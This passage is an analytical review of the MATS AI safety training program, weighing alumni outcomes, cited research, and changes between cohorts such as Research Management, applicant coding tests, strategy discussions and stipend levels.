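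Alumni valued their peers slightly more than their mentors. When MATS asked about each part of the program, 82% said peers were the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

### Alumni in capabilities work, and bad experiences

The survey is also relevant to the fear that MATS would supply people to capabilities work. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person out of 72. It explained in an erratum that two of the five people originally counted had not finished the program before Winter 2023–24, and two others had answered only in September 2024, after the report's data had been collected. Including the two late responses would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS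 thought this would be misleading because the figures left out other alumni who had also answered late.

The correction is reasonable, but the drop from 7% to 1.4% depends partly on a deadline. MATS knew of three people from the first four programs who described their work this way. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked with safety-related startups at an incubator. Three is a small number, but alumni who had gone into capabilities work may have been especially reluctant to tell a safety program about it.

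When MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed their careers, many said no. One called the experience "slightly negative" overall because it had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they didn't put all the blame on MATS. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their job. A doctoral student said their relationship with their supervisor had suffered slightly. One person complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a short talk had taken a lot of time away from research. MATS doesn't say how many people gave answers like these, and those with very bad experiences may not have responded.

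### More recent figures

MATS later reported higher figures, but still did not separate them by cohort. In its call for applications for Summer 2026, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. MATS's report on the extension after Winter 2023–24 covers a single group, but one later than the Winter 2022–23 and Summer 2023 cohorts.

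The only separate figures for Summer 2023 come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey. Of the ten respondents whose latest cohort was Summer 2023, nine worked at AI safety organizations and seven had published since MATS. Its table has no row for Winter 2022–23.

Ten responses out of 60 are too few to show much, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The table also looks wrong in places. It lists eight of the ten as working at frontier AI labs, so at least seven must be counted at both a lab and an AI safety organization. For one later cohort, it lists all 18 respondents at frontier labs. Whether these numbers result from the definition used or an error, they are not a sound basis for saying where the Summer 2023 scholars went.

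### Organizations and papers

Individual results are easier to check than percentages. Alumni of the Winter 2022–23 cohort founded Apollo Research and Timaeus, and the alumni survey includes differing statements about MATS's part in each.

One respondent wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Timaeus's research agenda is developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The respondent who discussed it called the program's influence "very hard to say", but guessed that something like the agenda would have appeared without MATS, more than a year later. Both are judgments by people who benefited from the program. The Timaeus answer is more believable because the respondent described what would probably have happened otherwise, but if the Apollo answer is right, the program had a larger effect on Apollo than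 on Timaeus.

MATS also lists two influential papers on activation steering from that cohort. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the researchers ran a model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between its internal activations on the two. Adding that difference to the model's activations while it wrote something else made the text more positive, with no further training. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* refined this by averaging the differences from many pairs of examples of a behavior, such as factual and made-up answers. MATS counts 475 citations for the first paper and 671 for the second.

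MATS's part in these papers is harder to establish. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* has seven authors, three of whom MATS names as its fellows, but the lead author was Alexander Turner, a mentor. Turner and another mentor, Evan Hubinger, also co-wrote the Llama 2 paper. The program clearly supplied collaborators, but it isn't known whether Turner would have found others without it, or taken longer. The papers do support Kidd's claim that MATS backed emerging research as well as safe choices.

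Citations of the papers on MATS's *Summer 2023* page are a rough test of the organizers' belief that impact is long-tailed. The page lists 18 papers, with about 3,860 citations in total. The three most cited papers account for 63% of that total, and the median paper has 56 citations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* has the most, with 1,062, and describes a way to break a model's internal activity down into parts that people can interpret. This distribution fits the organizers' belief, but citations are very uneven in most fields, and they measure attention from other researchers rather than any reduction in risk.

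Citation counts are also a poor guide to what scholars contributed. The second most cited paper, *Representation Engineering*, has 924 citations, and MATS identifies two of the 21 authors as fellows. Some work also appears under both cohorts. MATS mentions papers on situational awareness and the "reversal curse" (a failure of language models to learn that B is A after training on "A is B") in its description of Winter 2022–23, but lists them on the Summer 2023 page. Adding up the two cohorts' achievements would therefore count some of them twice.

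## What the organizers said they would change, and what they reported next

At the end of the Summer 2023 retrospective, Rocket and colleagues listed eight lessons for the next cohort, which did its research in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Some were firm plans and others only ideas. Their May 2024 report on that cohort named four main changes: a lower stipend, Research Management, a new campus and a new set of discussion groups. Only Research Management had been on the earlier list. The report doesn't go through that list, so the verdicts below come from comparing the two documents.

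| Planned change | Problem in Summer 2023 | Reported for Winter 2023–24 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter applicants harder | Some scholars seemed unlikely to do enough useful research to justify the mentoring | Programming tests for some applicants, and a description of each mentor's style | Partly done |
| Give more technical support | Scholar Support did not explicitly cover debugging, software tools or machine learning questions, and mentors only sometimes did | One workshop on language model evaluations and workflow, but no technical office hours | Not reported |
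| Support professional development | An hour of coaching a week suited short-term problems better than slow ones, such as learning to program well | Five workshops and seven strategy discussions, but no program-wide reading groups or coworking | Partly done |
| Help mentors manage research | Coaches could not tell mentors how scholars were doing | Weekly check-ins, summarized for mentors | Done |
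| Hold fewer seminars | There were 23, with low average attendance | 12 seminars | Done |
| Communicate more clearly | Among so many announcements, a sizable share of scholars missed an imminent deadline | Nothing on announcements | Not reported |
| Improve internal systems | A growing team needed better data collection, project management and staff development | More consistent surveys, but nothing on the rest | Partly done |
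| Hold social events earlier | Some scholars wanted more chances to socialize | A list of events without their timing | Not reported |

MATS may have made some of the changes marked "not reported". One mentor said scholars were very aware of MATS's deadlines, and one scholar credited a research manager with passing on relevant announcements and helping to set up cloud computing. "Done" means that MATS made the change, whether or not it solved the problem. For example, MATS cut the number of seminars because few people came to each one, but it didn't report whether attendance then rose.

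### Programming tests for applicants

The organizers thought they could have identified some of the weaker Summer 2023 scholars before admitting them. For the next cohort, each mentor wrote a statement of personal fit, so applicants who wanted close supervision could avoid a hands-off mentor. At the suggestion of Ethan Perez, a summer mentor, MATS also hired CodeSignal to test applicants to streams that run experiments. The tests covered general programming rather than machine learning.

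MATS could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. This defeated much of the tests' purpose, which was to save mentors time. One mentor chose applicants for coding interviews, then heard that MATS wanted to use such interviews only where really necessary, and none took place.

Of the accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. If both figures cover only people who took the test, those with perfect scores were nearly four times as likely to get in as the others. These figures show whom mentors chose but don't measure how those people performed afterwards. Mentors didn't follow the scores closely. Two mentors accepted a disproportionate share of the lower scorers who got in. One of them had turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect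 one, and later wished for applicants with more programming experience.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares CodeSignal scores with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts from Winter 2024–25 onwards. The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own website, so it needs some caution. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but among those who did, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to +0.02, with 57 to 71 scholars in each cohort.

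This is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because mentors rated only the people they had admitted, and someone who got in despite a low score presumably had other strengths. This selection can hide a real relationship between programming skill and research performance. The result does suggest that the scores don't help predict which of the admitted scholars will do best.

MATS admitted a slightly larger share of applicants to the Research Phase in Winter 2023–24 (63 of 429, or 15%) than in Summer 2023 (60 of 461, or 13%). But Neel Nanda's stream became harder to stay in. According to MATS's call for applications, nine of the 19 scholars who completed Nanda's previous Training Phase went on to the Research Phase. In Winter 2023–24, 10 of 30 did.

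### From confidential coaching to Research Management

Scholar Support was confidential so that scholars could safely admit to problems, but by December 2023 its staff suspected that confidentiality left "too much value on the table". They thought mentors would benefit from knowing how scholars were doing, and coaches could help more if they understood what mentors wanted.

Perez and MATS's London coordinator had tried an alternative that autumn, during the Extension Phase. Under the old system, two scholars with the same mentor could see different coaches, so nobody would notice if they had the same problem. In the pilot, each of Perez's scholars had a compulsory weekly check-in about progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, and the coordinator condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez was delighted with the reports and wished they had started sooner. MATS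 then made Research Management its main form of support, based on this pilot. Perez was the only mentor in the pilot and had helped to run it.

Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending the new service at 7.7 out of 10, with an NPS of only +7. They valued it at a median of $3,000 and thought it had gained them a median of four productive hours. All said they wanted to continue with their research manager except one, who wanted a different manager. Mentors benefited partly from learning things that scholars hadn't told them. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback that a research manager had passed on. Another used the reports to spot small problems and signs of dissatisfaction that they would probably have missed, and dealt with them at the next meeting.

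The typical scholar gained about as much from the new service as from the old one, with a median of 10 productive hours over ten weeks, compared with 8 over eight weeks in the summer. That is about an hour a week both times. The total rose from 658 hours to about 1,200, mainly because nearly twice as many people answered. The main improvements were that more scholars used the service and that mentors now benefited too. Of the 56 scholars who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager, while 82% of the summer cohort had used Scholar Support.

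It's harder to tell what MATS lost. Mentors' endorsements still counted towards admission to the Extension Phase, so scholars had as much reason as before to hide their difficulties. Support by default spares scholars the embarrassment of asking for it, as Rocket and colleagues argue, but a scholar in a compulsory meeting must still decide what to say, and may say less if a report goes to the mentor. The published results don't show whether anyone held back. One scholar described their research manager as someone they could "safely talk with", so the new arrangement still felt private to at least one person.

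MATS had promised to share information only with scholars' consent, but its report on the winter cohort doesn't explain how this worked. *About my Job*, a former research manager's account of working in London in 2025, describes summarizing meeting notes for mentors after removing anything sensitive. The author considered scholars a research manager's main responsibility. A careful manager can protect scholars this way, but they now depend on the manager's judgment instead of the earlier consent rule. In *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, another research manager mentions helping MATS track participants' engagement.

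Scholars could still take personal problems to the Community Manager, but the organizers had softened their position on programs separating Community Health from evaluation. They called this "essential" in December 2023 and recommended it "when appropriate" in May 2024.

The change looks reasonable for ordinary research problems, since mentors gain a lot from knowing that a project is stuck. But the argument for confidentiality was strongest for the few scholars with serious problems, and average ratings would barely change if some of them stopped asking for help.

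### Strategy discussions in place of Alignment 201

MATS also dropped Alignment 201, the course with the lowest ratings in Summer 2023. In its call for applications, MATS had still promised two weeks of training before the Research Phase, but only Nanda's scholars had a Training Phase. The others had seven weekly discussions during the Research Phase, on questions such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce the risk from AI. MATS explained that alumni reviewers had found the summer scholars much better at writing concrete plans than at explaining their theory of change.

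MATS enrolled scholars in the seven discussions unless they opted out. The median scholar attended four, and 57% would have preferred fewer or many fewer discussions. One complained that a session and its reading took about half a day, which became hard to spare as deadlines approached. Another found the conversations too basic, and many wanted better facilitators. Several of these complaints resemble those about Alignment 201, which suggests that a new curriculum couldn't solve the problem of teaching people with very different backgrounds while they were trying to finish a project.

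There are some signs that scholars got better at the skill the discussions were meant to teach. The median scholar earned 80% of the available points for the theory of change in their Research Plan, the same as for the project plan, so the gap seen in the summer had closed. The median for the threat model was 75%. But scholars' own ratings of their theories of change rose by only 1.25 points, the smallest gain among the four skills in the survey.

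The plans may have improved for reasons other than the discussions. MATS had redesigned the assignment around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form and held a workshop on theories of change. Scholars also had more reason to take the plan seriously, because 50 of the 63 applied for the Extension Phase, compared with 33 of 60 in the summer.

### The lower stipend

MATS and AI Safety Support, the organization that paid scholars, cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. They relied on a survey in which alumni gave the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have attended without a stipend. Excluding that group, the average was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. A stipend of $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, would have been enough for 85% of the alumni.

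Rocket and colleagues acknowledge survivorship bias in these answers, since anyone who found the stipend too low never joined and so never became an alumnus. The bias matters less for a cut from $40 to $30, because MATS had already lost the people who needed more than $40. It would newly lose people who needed between $30 and $40, and the survey could include them, presumably among the 15% whom $30 would not have satisfied.

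A bigger problem is that alumni answered in hindsight, knowing how much they had got out of the program, while an applicant choosing between MATS and a job has to guess. The share of applicants who would turn down $30 could therefore be well above 15%. MATS had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the stipend, but most such people would have no reason to tell MATS.

The organizers estimate that paying $30 an hour instead of $40 meant they could accept about 18 more scholars. The stipend budget for 63 scholars at $30 would have paid for about 47 at $40, a difference of 16. Their estimate therefore seems to treat stipends as almost the only cost of a place, although each scholar also needed housing, food and an office. The cohort grew only from 60 to 63. A full-time scholar received $12,000 for the ten-week Research Phase, compared with $12,800 for eight weeks in the summer.

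In its later report on the alumni survey, MATS gives the Summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month. That is the rate after the cut, since the earlier rate of $40 an hour comes to about $6,400 a month.

### The two cohorts side by side

| Measure | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 (NPS +69) | 9.2 (NPS +74) |
| Scholars' rating of mentors | 8.0 | 8.1 |
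| Scholars' likelihood of recommending the support service | 7.9 (NPS +28) | 7.9 (NPS +23) |
| Median productive hours gained from it | 8 in eight weeks | 10 in ten weeks |
| Seminars | 23 | 12 |
| Mentors' likelihood of recommending MATS | Not reported | 8.2 (NPS +37) |

The last row contains the first published figures on mentors' satisfaction. Rocket and colleagues suspect that one mentor's answer of 2 was artificially low because of circumstances unrelated to the program. The survey's percentages suggest that about 19 mentors responded, so the average without the 2 would be about 8.5.

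Mentors were less pleased with what MATS did for their own research, and many fewer than expected said it had advanced their agenda. The organizers attributed this to the high expectations of first-time mentors. When MATS asked mentors about the biggest effect of their mentoring, one mentor named the line of work on steering vectors that came out of the Winter 2022–23 cohort. That adds a little to the evidence that the program mattered to the activation steering papers, though it is again the opinion of someone involved.

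The differences between the cohorts are small. In a group of 60, the NPS rises by five points if three people answer 9 instead of 8. Even if scholars really were slightly happier, it would be impossible to tell why, because MATS changed the stipend, support, curriculum, campus and length of the program all at once. Of the 23 mentors listed in the body of the report, 16 were new, though the introduction puts the total at 20. The subjects also changed. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the symposium talks, compared with about a fifth of the projects in the summer.

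MATS could have learned more by changing one thing for some streams and not others. A few mentors had no research manager, so a rough comparison was possible, but the report doesn't give their scholars' results separately.

Some other winter results are informative without a comparison. Of the 42 scholars who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for the Extension Phase, 30 received funding. That is better evidence of good proposals than scholars' confidence in writing them, which rose about as much as in the summer. Mentors thought 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed could probably publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if the scholars wanted to. They thought 23 could get a job on an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a safety research organization. These forecasts are more useful than a score out of 10 because MATS could later check them against what happened.

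### What survives in 2026

MATS has kept Research Management, and according to its *Frequently asked questions*, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week. In a MATS recruitment post, senior research manager Daniel Filan writes that scholars credit the service with an average of 18% more work done, up from 14% in Winter 2023–24. Filan reasons that if these estimates are right, a manager with six scholars adds about as much as one extra scholar. Filan considers the estimates' accuracy "plausible but not obvious".

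Evaluation has become somewhat more independent of mentors. MATS admits fellows to the extension, which now lasts 6 to 12 months, based on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of fellows' assignments (MATS, 2026). Fellows still need a mentor's good opinion, so they still have a reason to hide problems from mentors.

MATS also still tests applicants, and now does so before mentors read applications, as the organizers had wanted in 2023. Applicants to the Empirical track, which is for experimental research, take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an overview from the same unsigned project as the CodeSignal analysis, advised dropping or playing down CodeSignal, but the current tests may not be CodeSignal's. MATS now accepts about 4–7% of applicants.

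MATS kept the strategy discussions for Summer 2024 but ran them for fewer weeks. Its 2026 program pages advertise seminars and workshops, but not strategy discussions or a separate Training Phase.

MATS no longer offers the lower stipend. In Summer 2026, fellows received $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour for full-time work. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, which brings the rate back to $40 an hour.
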